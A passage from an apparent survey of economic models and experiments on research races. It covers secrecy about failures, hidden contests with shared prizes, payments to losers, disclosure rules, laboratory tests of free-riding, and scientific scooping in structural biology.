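| Good | Good | 17.3 months | 17.3 months | 17.3 months |
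| Good | Bad | 12.5 months | 12.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Bad | Good | 1.7 months | 6.6 months | 4.2 months |
| Bad | Bad | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 0 months |

An established firm with a bad test leaves early. It would have to stay for a year to find out whether the startup's test was good, and even good news would then come too late to make the project worthwhile. The startup can learn the established firm's result within two months, so it waits even if its own test was bad. The firms quit together and are equally likely to win unless only the startup's test is good, in which case the startup continues alone. Overall, the startup wins 20.6 per cent of the time and the established firm 18.8 per cent.

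The disadvantage comes entirely from the difference in what each firm can learn from the other. Awaya and Krishna show that if firms cannot see each other quit, the better-informed firm has the higher expected profit. Even when firms can see each other quit, each gains from improving its own information, so the established firm has no reason to dismiss its experienced researchers. The result is less certain when the firms are about equally well informed, because a second equilibrium then exists in which their roles are reversed.

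As in Moscarini and Squintani's race, the firms' main error is persisting too long. When both tests are bad, a planner would not start, but the firms race for nearly two months. When only the startup's test is good, the firms do the planner's amount of work but finish it later. The total chance of a breakthrough is therefore 39.4 per cent, higher than the 38.1 per cent the planner would choose.

### Dead ends that firms keep quiet

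A firm may have a private signal before the race, but it also learns from its failures during the race, and it may gain by letting its rivals repeat them. Andrew Wiles worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in secret, and every six months he published an old paper of his so that colleagues would not notice what he was doing. In the Polymath Project, started by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, 27 people worked on a problem openly on a blog. They discarded one another's bad ideas and solved a more general version in 37 days.

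Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, argue that secrecy about failures is especially costly in drug research. Companies try 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for each drug, and only about five reach human trials. Competing companies work through similar lists without telling one another which compounds were toxic or useless.

The later version of their model, in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2013), has two firms and two lines of research. A result on the risky line is worth a large prize with probability $\mu_0$ and otherwise proves the line is a dead end. A result on the safe line is always worth a small prize. Each prize goes to the first firm to reach it. One firm produces results faster than the other, and both start on the risky line.

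A planner would keep both firms on the risky line until either has a result, announce the result, and then move both to the safe line. But a firm that has found a dead end would rather have the safe line to itself, so it switches without telling its rival. The rival keeps searching for something that does not exist, and this wasted search is the first of the model's two losses.

The other loss comes from what a firm infers from its rival's silence. Suppose that a rival who produces results at rate $\lambda$ has announced nothing by time $t$. If the risky line is good, the rival has found nothing, which has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the line is a dead end, the rival may also have found this out, moved to the safe line and not yet finished there, which brings the probability of silence up to $e^{-\lambda t}(1+\lambda t)$. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that the line is good:

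$$\mu_t=\frac{\mu_0}{1+(1-\mu_0)\lambda t}.$$

The belief falls faster if the rival is more productive, because a productive rival's silence is stronger evidence of a hidden failure. In equilibrium, the slower firm eventually abandons the risky line, even if neither firm has found a problem with it. The faster firm stays until one of them has a result.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with figures from the American drug industry. The risky line has a one-in-six chance of being good, in which case it is worth \$1.4 billion, while the safe line is worth \$87 million. The faster firm takes an average of about 15 months to get a result and the slower one 38. After 36 months without news, the slower firm's estimate of the chance that the risky line is good has fallen from 17 to under 6 per cent. Its expected prize from the risky line is then about \$79 million, less than the safe line offers,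 so it switches.

In this example, the firms do 14.9 years of risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years under the planner, and spend \$499 million instead of \$382 million. Almost all of the lost profit comes from repeating dead ends. Early switching costs the firms very little, but Akcigit and Liu note that it can delay a new drug by almost four years, which would matter much more if the calculation included patients.

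They find that the loss hardly depends on how much the safe line is worth. Even if it yields a net profit of only one dollar, firms conceal their dead ends and lose \$19.3 million, or 12 per cent of what they could earn by cooperating. This prediction is less robust than it may appear, because a firm that gains less than a dollar from secrecy would give it up for almost any reason, such as its reputation among scientists or a small payment for disclosure.

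Firms switch early here only because they don't share their dead ends. Free-riding isn't a cause, since a rival's success can only hurt the other firm. Unlike in the races over feasibility, a firm also learns nothing from its own lack of results, because Akcigit and Liu assume that results arrive equally fast on good lines and bad ones.

### When hidden results encourage research

In these models, secrecy makes some firms give up too soon. It has the opposite effect in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper described above. In that model, everyone can use a good project, as in the oil-drilling example, but researchers do not see one another's results.

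In a variant of the earlier example, two researchers who start with a belief of 50 per cent take turns, each deciding once a year whether to run an experiment. Each experiment costs 1 and, if the project is good, pays 20 with a probability of one tenth. If results are public, the researchers stop after seven failures in total, whereas a planner would have them run ten experiments.

Now suppose that results are private and that a researcher with no success so far puts the chance that the project is good at 30 per cent. Alone, she would stop, because one more experiment is worth its cost only above 34.5 per cent. If she stops, her colleague infers that her experiments have failed and may stop too. If she continues, he has to consider that she may have succeeded, since a researcher who knows that the project is good never stops. He may therefore run another experiment, and she will learn its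 result by watching whether he carries on. She then gets the information from two experiments while running only one, which is worthwhile if her belief is above 27.6 per cent. This is close to the planner's threshold of 26 per cent.

Her colleague knows that she may be bluffing, which limits the effect. Renault and colleagues prove that researchers who have had no success always stop eventually if the project is bad. In any Nash equilibrium, they run at least as many experiments before stopping as they would if results were public. The abstract of the 2026 version describes experimentation as "weakly higher" with private results. For some starting beliefs, the amount of experimentation is the same in at least one equilibrium.

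The other bounds apply to equilibria in which nobody chooses at random and nobody reads a decision to stop as a sign of success. In these equilibria, the total number of experiments is at most one below the planner's number and less than twice that number. In the example, the researchers would run at least ten experiments. They may run too many because each can come to regard the other's persistence as uninformative, and then only her own failures make her more pessimistic. But such equilibria do not always exist. When researchers have to choose at random, the only general guarantee is that they run at least as many experiments as they would with public results.

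Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), also titled *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, studied almost the same game but let the researchers talk to one another. With public results, talking does not help. With private results, Renault and colleagues report, the researchers can reach the planner's amount of experimentation if they are optimistic enough at the start. A researcher who has succeeded loses nothing by saying so, but the timing matters, because a delay keeps the others from relying on her results while they still have reason to run their own experiments.

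Hidden results are useful in this game for two reasons, neither of which holds in a winner-take-all race. First, a researcher wants her colleague to keep experimenting because she will benefit if he succeeds, whereas a firm in a race would rather its rival stopped. Second, she can bluff only because her colleague cannot tell whether she has already succeeded. In Moscarini and Squintani's race a success ends the contest, and in Akcigit and Liu's the winner has to announce it to collect the prize, so rivals can tell that a firm still working has not won. Competition can even make openness better than secrecy. In the stopping game that Ozdenoren and colleagues study, sharing results can raise both welfare and experimentation.

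## Prize-sharing, disclosure and deadlines as corrections

Contest organizers, regulators and people who draft research agreements can change who receives the rewards and what researchers learn about one another. The right change depends on why researchers underinvest. Publishing failures saves money when firms would otherwise repeat one another's failed work, but it discourages contestants who are close to giving up. The table pairs each cause of underinvestment with a correction and the facts the designer needs.

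| Why researchers do too little | Correction | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is below the social value | A larger prize | The social value |
| The prize is too small and nobody can raise it | Hide successes until a deadline and split the prize | The cost of effort and its chance of success |
| Losers gain from a rival's success | Losers pay the winner | Who won, and what a loser gains |
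| Losers gain, and nobody can tell who won | Divide the reward by effort | Each researcher's effort when the breakthrough comes |
| Teammates wait for one another | A deadline that nobody will extend | When to close the project |
| Firms repeat one another's dead ends | Payments for reporting them | Whether a report is true |

### A larger prize

In the public winner-take-all race with constant costs, raising the prize to the social value fully corrects underinvestment, because researchers then stop at the first-best belief. But an organiser who pays the prize herself will offer much less. Suppose a breakthrough in the running example is worth 5 to her. A larger prize makes a breakthrough more likely but leaves her with less if one happens, and her best choice is about 1.2. The chance of a breakthrough is then 40 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in the first-best.

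Many organisers also have a fixed budget. In 2006 the film company Netflix offered \$1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in its recommendation algorithm. An organiser in that position can still choose how to divide the prize and when to announce successes.

### Hiding successes and splitting the prize

Halac and colleagues explain these choices with an example of two contestants working over two years. The breakthrough has a 50% chance of being possible. If it is, a contestant's work in a given year has a 50% chance of success. A year's work costs 0.1, the prize is 1, and nobody sees anyone else's effort. If both contestants succeed in the same year, they split the prize.

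Suppose first that the organiser announces successes and the winner takes all. Both contestants work in the first year. If both fail, their belief that the breakthrough is possible drops to 20 per cent. A second year's work is then worth only 0.075 to each if the other also works, so they do not both continue. A contestant working alone would just break even.

Now suppose the organiser hides successes but still gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. A contestant who has failed knows only about her own failure, so she puts the chance that the breakthrough is possible at one third. This higher estimate doesn't strengthen her incentive to continue, because she can win only if her rival has also failed, and in that case the chance is 20 per cent again. There is a one-in-six chance that her rival has already won, so her expected gain from a second year falls to 0.0625. If a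 year's work cost 0.07, she would continue in the public contest but not in the hidden one.

Sharing the prize without hiding successes also fails. Suppose the organiser announces successes but splits the prize between everyone who succeeds by the end of the second year. After two failures, the second year is worth 0.075, as before. After one success, the other contestant knows that the breakthrough is possible and works for half the prize, although the organiser needs only one success. Sharing therefore reduces the reward for being first and makes waiting more attractive. With these numbers, a contestant who expects her rival to work in the first year would rather rest, because resting brings her 0.0875 and working brings her 0.075.

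If the organiser both hides successes and splits the prize, a contestant who has failed once does not know whether her rival has succeeded. If he has, the breakthrough is certainly possible, and another year's work is worth 0.25 to her, a one-in-two chance of half the prize. If he has also failed, it is worth 0.075. Weighted by the probability of each case, the average is 0.104, just above the cost, so both contestants work in both years. This raises the chance of a breakthrough from 37.5 to 47 per cent.

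The organiser wants more effort only when everyone has failed so far, but contestants would be discouraged if they knew this. Keeping results secret prevents them from finding out, and sharing the prize means they can still gain if a rival has already succeeded.

### When the hidden contest does better

The same reasoning works with any number of contestants in continuous time. Let $f=e^{-\lambda T}$ be the chance that a contestant who works until time $T$ fails although the breakthrough is possible. In that case somebody succeeds with probability $1-f^N$, and each contestant expects an equal part of the prize. She succeeds with probability $1-f$, so a success is worth $w(1-f^N)/[N(1-f)]$ to her on average. She judges the project by her own failures alone and stops when

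$$\lambda w\cdot\frac{1-f^N}{N(1-f)}\cdot\frac{p_0f}{p_0f+1-p_0}=c .$$

In the running example with two researchers, $f$ is 0.4. Each works for up to 11 months, compared with 8 in the public race, and the chance of a breakthrough is 42 per cent instead of 37.5 per cent. A public race would need a prize of 1.45 to match that chance.

The hidden contest does better than the public race if contestants keep working past the point where they would stop in the public race. At that point, a contestant is indifferent about continuing if all her rivals have failed. In the hidden contest she can't tell whether they have, so she continues if she would want to do so knowing that at least one rival had succeeded. With two contestants, this requires $\lambda w/2 > c$.

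Halac and colleagues prove a more general result for contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. If $\lambda w/2$ is below $c$, the public winner-take-all contest gives the highest chance of a breakthrough. If $\lambda w/N$ is above $c$, it is best to hide all successes and share the prize equally. Between these limits, the organiser should share the prize equally and stay silent until $n$ contestants have succeeded, where $n$ is the largest number for which $\lambda w/n$ is at least $c$. In the running example $n$ is five, so if ten people competed, she would announce only the fifth success.

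Secrecy matters less when contestants are confident from the start. If everyone knew the breakthrough was possible, there would be no discouraging news to hide, and the public winner-take-all contest would be best.

### How many contestants, and at what cost

Halac and colleagues give another numerical example in an earlier version of their paper. The initial belief is 90 per cent, effort costs 0.4 a year, the prize is 1 and $\lambda$ is 2 a year. A public winner-take-all race then has an 87.5 per cent chance of a breakthrough, however many people compete, and the contestants' combined effort costs 0.25 on average. The table shows results for hidden equal-sharing contests, calculated from the stopping condition.

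| Contestants | Each works for up to | Chance of a breakthrough | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 months | 87.5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 16.2 months | 89.6% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 12.5 months | 89.8% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 9.7 months | 89.9% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 7.6 months | 89.8% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 3.2 months | 89.6% | 0.86 |

Four contestants are best by a very small margin, and two achieve nearly all of the gain. The gain looks small because the breakthrough is impossible one time in ten. When it is possible, the chance of missing it falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.14 per cent. A public race would need a prize of about 14 to do as well.

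The extra effort reduces the contestants' profits. With four contestants, each expects to earn about 0.05 after costs, compared with 0.16 in a public race, so even a modest entry cost would keep some away.

A planner has to count these costs, although an organiser who cares only about getting the breakthrough can ignore them. Much of the added work takes place after somebody has succeeded. With four contestants, society gains from the hidden contest only if the breakthrough is worth more than about 19 times the prize. With two contestants, the threshold is about 9 times the prize. In the running example it is about twice the prize, because contestants there start out less confident. If the breakthrough has a social value of 5, the hidden contest in that example is worth 1.80, compared with 1.66 for the public race and 1.98 for the first-best.

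A planner who could raise the prize would do better still. Halac and colleagues contrast their result with Moroni's result that full disclosure is best when the organiser has no budget limit. Hidden sharing is a way to get more out of a fixed prize.

### Keeping the secret

The organiser has to promise to keep any success secret and the contest open until the deadline. Once somebody succeeds, though, she has what she wanted and would like to use it immediately. If contestants expect her to do so, they will infer from her silence that everyone has failed so far, and the contest becomes public again.

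A contestant who has succeeded might also want to tell her rivals, so that they give up and leave her the whole prize. But the news would encourage them by proving that the breakthrough is possible, as well as discourage them by showing that they will have to share. If $\lambda w/N$ is at least $c$, the encouragement is stronger and they would work harder, so she keeps quiet. Successes must also be easy to verify, because a contestant's word is not enough.

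Halac and colleagues apply the comparison to patent law. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while other countries gave it to the first to file an application. Under a first-to-file rule, inventors file at once, which makes their success public and gives them all the rights. Under the old American rule they could wait, and disputes over who had been first often ended with both sides sharing the rights. The American rule might therefore have produced more inventions when it was unclear whether an invention was possible. This reasoning leaves out the main argument for early filing, that other inventors can build on what they read.

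### Paying the losers, or charging them

Secrecy does not remove the incentive to free-ride when a rival's success is useful in itself. Wu corrects this with a contract that leaves the loser neither better nor worse off and gives the rest to the winner, which restores the first-best outcome even if effort is hidden.

In Wu's example of drug companies, suppose that a better drug brings the winner 1.2 and costs the loser 0.2, as in one row of the earlier table of losers' payoffs. The regulator makes the winner pay the loser 0.2, so the winner's gain falls to 1 and the loser's loss disappears. The companies now give up when their belief falls to the first-best level of 0.20, instead of continuing until it falls to between 0.14 and 0.17. The regulator needs to know who won and what the new drug costs the others, but not when the research began, how much anyone spent or how likely success was.

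When losers benefit from the winner's discovery, free-riding can be corrected by having them pay the winner for that benefit. In Wu's example of anglers on an unfamiliar lake, each angler could put a stake into a pot that goes to whoever catches the first fish. If nobody catches anything, they get their stakes back. Each stake has to equal what an angler gains from learning that the lake has fish.

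The same contract works for the ten researchers who each stopped at a belief of one third. If the other nine each pay the finder the 10 they gain from a success, the group continues until its belief falls to the first-best level of 0.083. All ten would sign such a contract in advance, but once somebody succeeds, each loser would rather keep the money, so the contract works only if it can be enforced.

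The contract doesn't account for benefits to outsiders, so a sponsor has to add these to the winner's reward. It can handle researchers who differ in how much time or money they have, if each loser's guarantee is proportional to her resources. It fails when they differ in ability, because a planner would want the less productive researchers to stop at a different belief from the others, and a single bonus for winning can be right only for the most productive.

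### When nobody can say who won

Two mathematicians who prove a theorem together may be unable to tell whose idea mattered, or may think it improper to ask. If they simply agree to split the prize, they will put in too little effort. Wu shows that they can instead divide the gain according to each person's share of the total effort when the breakthrough occurs.

Dividing the gain in proportion to each researcher's effort at the moment of the breakthrough gives the same incentives as paying the winner. A researcher's chance of having made the breakthrough equals her share of the effort at that moment, so receiving that share of the gain is worth as much to her as having that chance of winning all of it. In the running example, both researchers then work at full effort until the belief falls to 0.20, and each receives 0.5, whereas they hardly worked at all under an unconditional split.

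The rule ignores all earlier effort, so it is simpler than a full record of who did what, but someone must still verify effort at one moment. That is easy in Wu's example of computer makers who finance a chip start-up, because their payments are recorded, but hard for two people thinking about a theorem. Researchers who sensed that success was near could also work hard just long enough to earn a larger share. Wu's model rules this out by assuming that breakthroughs come without warning.

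### A payment that grows with failure

Hu and Zou design a contract for the teams in their model, which share every success equally and gain less from each extra hour within a period. If exactly one member succeeds in a period, each of the others pays that person a share $\vartheta_t$ of what the success is worth to them. If several succeed at once, nobody pays. The share is

$$\vartheta_t=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta\,\gamma\,\lambda N\,p_t\,e^{-\lambda(N-1)k_t}},$$

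where $\delta$ is the discount factor per period, $\gamma$ is the value of a success relative to the safe activity, $p_t$ is the belief at the start of the period and $k_t$ is each member's first-best effort. Everyone then chooses the first-best effort, and nobody ever has to pay out more than she has gained.

In one of Hu and Zou's examples, ten researchers are almost certain at the start that the project is good, and a success doubles each one's income. Under the formula, losers pay about 11 per cent of the value of a success in the first period, and this share rises towards 50 per cent as failures accumulate. At 50 per cent, losers pay their entire gain, so they neither gain nor lose from another researcher's success, as in Wu's contract.

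The payment starts low because researchers with neutral losers would work too hard early on, as Lee and Wilde's racers do. Hu and Zou's rule gives a loser roughly the value of her place just before the success, which was the right payoff in that race. In the first period of the example, a loser keeps 1.78 times the value of the safe activity, compared with about 1.75 times for a place in the team.

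To set the payment this precisely, the designer has to know the hazard rate, the discount factor, the team's belief and the first-best effort in every period, and a mistake in any of them changes the payment. Wu's contract requires none of this information, but it is exactly right only if every unit of effort costs the same.

### Paying for dead ends

A firm that keeps a dead end to itself lets its rivals waste money on it. Akcigit and Liu propose a third party that collects instalments from the firms in advance to reward those that report dead ends. If the payments are large enough that firms join, report a dead end as soon as they find it and don't quietly leave afterwards, the firms do what a planner would want. Akcigit and Liu compare the rewards to patents for failed research and point out that some academic fields already publish proofs that something cannot be done.

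The reward for reporting a dead end has to compensate the firm for the time it would otherwise have had alone on the safer line of research while its rival was still searching the dead end. The third party must also be able to check the report, because a firm would have an incentive to call a promising line a dead end if this made its rival abandon it.

Rewarding reports of dead ends is compatible with hiding successes because the two policies concern different kinds of information. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a dead end proves that further work on that line is useless, so sharing it only prevents waste. In a contest where feasibility is uncertain, a rival's lack of success doesn't prove that the goal is impossible, but it makes everyone less hopeful. When the prize is too small, contestants already give up too soon, and this news makes them give up sooner.

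### When forced disclosure backfires

Regulators often require disclosure without paying for it. In 2015 the World Health Organization declared that researchers have a duty to publish the results of clinical trials, including negative ones. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) ask in *Information disclosure in preemption races* whether such rules help when firms are racing.

In one model, research costs nothing and firms decide only when to launch a project. The first firm to launch a good project earns 1, and each launch has a fixed cost. A firm that waits may see a failure, which shows that the project is bad, so the longer it waits without seeing one, the more confident it becomes. Suppose the project has an even chance of being good, launching costs 0.7, and each of two firms would discover a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year. If firms must publish failures, they launch after about six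 months. If failures stay secret, they wait at least a year, because a firm whose rival has not launched must suspect that the rival has privately seen a failure.

Disclosure does not change the firms' profits, which are zero with or without it. The firms learn faster when failures are public, but competition to launch first cancels the whole benefit. In both cases they launch every good project and 43 per cent of the bad ones. Disclosure changes only the timing, so a planner who worries more than the firms do about launching bad projects would prefer secrecy, because it delays those launches.

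A disclosure rule can do harm when firms disclose at different rates. A firm that discloses less than its rival learns more than it reveals, and this head start lets it earn a profit. Suppose launching costs 0.6, one firm never publishes its failures and the other does so half the time. A rule that raises both rates by 50 percentage points helps both firms learn faster, but the less informed firm also becomes a threat sooner. If the firm that launches second gets nothing, the firms' joint profit falls by 17 per cent.

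If the second firm instead earns 0.2 from a good project, the same rule raises the firms' gain from the race by 12 per cent. This gain is measured relative to what each firm could get by letting the other launch. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a regulator should make competition less winner-take-all before promoting openness.

They also find that a regulator who pays for disclosure should pay a moderate amount. With a small payment neither firm discloses, and with a large one both do, which leaves them equal and without profits. At the best payment, each firm in effect chooses at random, with equal odds, between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so half the time only one publishes and the other gets ahead. The regulator would have to accept a policy that works by making the firms unequal. The best payment is also calculated from the firms' profits alone, and counting the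 benefit to patients of knowing that a drug failed could easily tip the balance towards full disclosure.

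## Evidence from laboratory experiments and from science

To apply the corrections in the last section, a designer needs to know quantities such as the hazard rate and the initial chance that the breakthrough is possible. Outsiders rarely know these for a real race, so they can seldom tell whether the contestants are doing too little. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets these quantities and can calculate the equilibrium and the first-best before anyone plays.

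### Free-riding on a partner's results

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested Keller and colleagues' game on 100 people at a university in Sydney, who played six games each in groups of two or three. At any moment a player could choose a safe option that paid 10 points a second or a risky one that had an even chance of being good. A good risky option paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one never paid. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average, which has the same effect as a discount rate. A person playing alone should try the risky option until her belief that it is good falls to 23 per cent, but a cooperating pair should continue until their belief falls to 10 per cent.

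In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so players could learn from one another's results. In the control groups, each player's option was good or bad independently of the others', so a partner's results were uninformative.

In every Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one member of a pair chooses the safe option when the players put the probability that the risky option is good between 23 and 34 per cent. In this range, players who could learn from a partner spent half their time on the risky option, compared with 78 per cent in the control groups. Groups of three behaved almost the same as pairs. Hoelzemann and Klein conclude that the players were free-riding.

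The results fit the theory only loosely, though. Even when players were optimistic enough that each should have worked whatever her partner did, pairs who could learn from each other worked less than the control pairs, 68 per cent of the time against 90. Most of the gap therefore existed before free-riding should have begun. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to hold back later but misjudged when to start. The gap did widen for pairs in the range of beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding, but not for groups of three.

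Players also took turns. Before the first success, exactly one member of a pair was working 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control pairs. This looks more like the role-swapping equilibria than the better equilibrium described by Hörner and colleagues, in which both players work until their belief falls to the level at which a lone player would stop. Players still gained from each other's results. Average earnings were a fifth higher in pairs who could learn from each other than in control pairs, and nearly 50 per cent higher in groups of three.

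The experiment provides much less evidence on whether groups give up too soon. The belief fell below 23 per cent in only two of the six games. Equilibrium effort is zero below that level, but pairs still used the risky option about half the time. The control players persisted even longer, so generosity towards a partner is an unlikely explanation. Results on stopping vary across experiments. In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, a thesis, both groups and single decision-makers gave up earlier than predicted, and neither risk aversion nor faulty updating of beliefs seemed to explain it.

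### Teams that share the reward

Experimental evidence goes against the prediction that visible effort makes a team work less. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, tested a two-stage version of Bonatti and Hörner's model on 384 students in Amsterdam, who played 30 rounds online with changing partners. Each project had an even chance of being feasible. If it was, the chance of a breakthrough in each stage equalled the average effort of the two partners, and a breakthrough paid €13 to both. Full effort cost €2 and half effort cost €0.50.

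If both partners work at full effort in the first stage, a feasible project is certain to succeed, so if the project fails, it must be impossible. The first-best is therefore to do all the work in the first stage. The table compares the first-best with the equilibrium and with what the students did. The last row is calculated from the average efforts.

| | Hidden: predicted | Hidden: observed | Visible: predicted | Visible: observed | First-best |
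|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in first stage | 34% | 61% | 10% | 71% | 100% |
| Effort in second stage | 65% | 34% | 77% | 27% | 0% |
| Chance of a breakthrough | 38% | 37% | 40% | 39% | 50% |

Students worked far harder in the first stage than the theory predicts, and harder still when their partners could see their effort. The difference between visible and hidden effort is only marginally significant (p = 0.058), but the theory predicts a large difference in the opposite direction.

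The students understood the game. Those who saw a partner work hard and fail became more pessimistic and did less afterwards, and they expected their partners to react the same way. The students still worked hard at the start. Brütt thinks that people set an example when others can see them, and so establish a norm of high effort. When partners had separate projects and a success by either one paid both, first-stage effort was lower and close to the prediction, perhaps because the partners felt less like a team. Their second-stage effort was about 39 per cent, well below the predicted 61.

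Brütt concludes that teams largely overcome free-riding, but the last row of the table supports only the narrower claim that the students overcame procrastination. Although they did much more of the work early, their eventual chance of success was almost exactly what the theory predicts, well short of the first-best. Working earlier might matter a great deal in a project without a deadline, where delay can last for years, but Brütt's students had only two stages, so they could not wait for long.

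### Hidden contests and public ones

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested the two-period contests of Halac and colleagues on 56 people in Alaska. In each period, a contestant could draw a poker chip from a bag of 20. A green chip counted as a success, and the prize was \$40. The bag had a one-in-five chance of holding no green chips, which represented a case where no breakthrough was possible. A contestant who chose not to draw received \$6.

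Deck and Kimbrough varied the proportion of green chips, whether contestants learned the result of each other's first draw, and whether the first contestant to succeed took the whole prize or all who succeeded shared it. The main decision is whether to draw again after failing once. The table gives the expected value of that second draw, calculated from the experiment's numbers. A contestant who cares only about her average earnings draws again if this value exceeds \$6.

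| Contest | 25% green chips | 50% green chips | 75% green chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all, both have failed | \$6.06 | \$7.50 | \$3.75 |
| Hidden, winner takes all | \$4.92 | \$5.00 | \$2.34 |
| Hidden, shared prize | \$5.86 | \$8.33 | \$7.97 |

With 75 per cent green chips, the hidden shared contest should do much better than the public race, and it did. Contestants who had failed drew again 60 percentage points more often. With 25 per cent green chips, the public race should do better, but Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference. That was a weak test, because a wrong choice cost contestants only a few cents.

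The theory fails more clearly in hidden contests where the winner takes all. It predicts that nobody will draw again, but many people did. With 75 per cent green chips, they drew again 43 percentage points more often than in the public race, where a second draw was worth more. They may have paid too little attention to their rivals. A contestant who forgot she had a rival would value the second draw at \$15. Hiding results may therefore prolong effort even without prize-sharing, but at the contestants' own expense.

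Sharing the prize when results were public led to duplicated effort, as predicted. With 75 per cent green chips, contestants were 59 percentage points more likely to draw again if their rival had already succeeded than if both had failed.

About two-thirds of contestants also entered when only one chip in 20 was green, giving up \$6 for a first draw worth at most \$1.60. The design may have encouraged this, because contestants were entered in a contest unless they crossed it out on their forms. Everyone also saw the hidden shared contest first and the public ones later, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences, although Deck and Kimbrough let people change earlier answers.

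An experiment on a different kind of contest gives some independent support for hiding results. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied contests in which participants pay for each attempt and the best result by a fixed date wins. In theory, a public leaderboard can reduce both the number of attempts and the quality of the winning one, and their laboratory results largely matched this prediction.

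### Do racers spend too much?

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a small head start can be enough to make a follower give up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a related model with 94 people in Montreal, who ran 470 races in pairs. The first to collect 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both bought points, each received an extra one, representing learning from a rival's research. A player who bought nothing learned nothing, so she could not free-ride.

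In equilibrium, tied players both buy two points in every round. If one is at least two points ahead, the follower quits and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace of one point a round. When both start from zero, each spends 4.8 and together they net 10.4, compared with the 16.8 they could have netted by coordinating.

The table gives the share of the best possible joint earnings that players lost. In the short races, each player began with eight points, plus any head start.

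| Start of the race | Long race: predicted loss | Long race: observed loss | Short race: predicted loss | Short race: observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 38% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| One player two points ahead | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| One player four points ahead | 0% | 14% | 0% | 6% |

Players therefore did overinvest, but not always where the theory predicts. They wasted less money than predicted in tied races, because one player often moved ahead and investment then fell. They wasted more than predicted in unequal races, because followers kept investing. A player two points behind bought two points 61 per cent of the time and nothing only 21 per cent, and the leader responded by spending heavily too. Almost all of the followers' money was wasted, as players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of races. Followers gave up reliably only when they were at least five points behind.

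Behaviour moved towards the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so inexperience caused some of the excess. But research directors may enter only a few such races in a career, and they too may find it hard to stop.

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), an older experiment, gave the theory less support. It tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race, which predicts that leaders work harder than followers. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie, however, found that leaders do work harder. Progress in their race was certain once a player had paid for it, whereas a follower in Zizzo's race could hope to catch up by luck.

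Racers can sometimes restrain themselves. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their investment jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. This fits the earlier suggestion that firms able to see one another's spending might race slowly, but suggests that such an arrangement would be fragile.

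None of these laboratory races includes patients, consumers or anyone else who would benefit from the breakthrough without competing for it. The experiments therefore test business stealing and free-riding, but not the underinvestment that arises when the prize is worth less than the breakthrough's social value.

### What the loser of a scientific race keeps

In science, the loser's share is easier to measure than effort. The structural biologists in *Scooped!* who came second received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners and were 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, they were almost 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and 24 per cent less likely to write a highly cited paper.

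Hill and Stein conclude that these races are not winner-take-all. If citations are a fair measure of reward, a scientist beaten by a rival loses about a fifth of what she would have won. Business stealing and the pressure to overinvest are then much weaker than in Loury's race, where the loser gets nothing.

According to Kellogg Insight, scientists' fears of being scooped are exaggerated. Scientists who overestimate the penalty for being scooped will race as though the winner took a larger share of the rewards than she does, so a measure of the actual rewards could understate how hard they compete.

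The figures also cover only losers who had solved the structure before the winner published. The data omit teams that were halfway through at that point and gave up, which probably kept much less. They also omit teams that lost hope and quit before anyone succeeded, and teams that never started because they expected somebody else to do the work. The models predict underinvestment in these cases, so the database could contain many vigorous races even if scientists were neglecting many worthwhile problems.

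Exit from a race is easier to observe in drug research, because companies have to register their clinical trials. An economist could use these records to check whether rivals tend to quit almost together, as Moscarini and Squintani's model implies. But the records show little about how much work a company does each day, and nothing about projects it abandons before the first trial.

### Speed and quality in structural biology

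The models in the earlier sections treat a breakthrough as all or nothing, but a scientist can also choose between publishing a rough answer early and a careful answer later. Hill and Stein (2025) model this choice in *Race to the Bottom*. In their model, more important projects attract more rivals, and the fear of being second makes scientists publish sooner, so the most important work is the most hurried and the worst executed.

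Hill and Stein test the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The archive scores each structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. They measure importance by the number of citations a structure is predicted to attract, based on facts known before the project begins, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discuss it.

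Structures at the 90th percentile of importance were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60 per cent. Scientists finished the more important structures over two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

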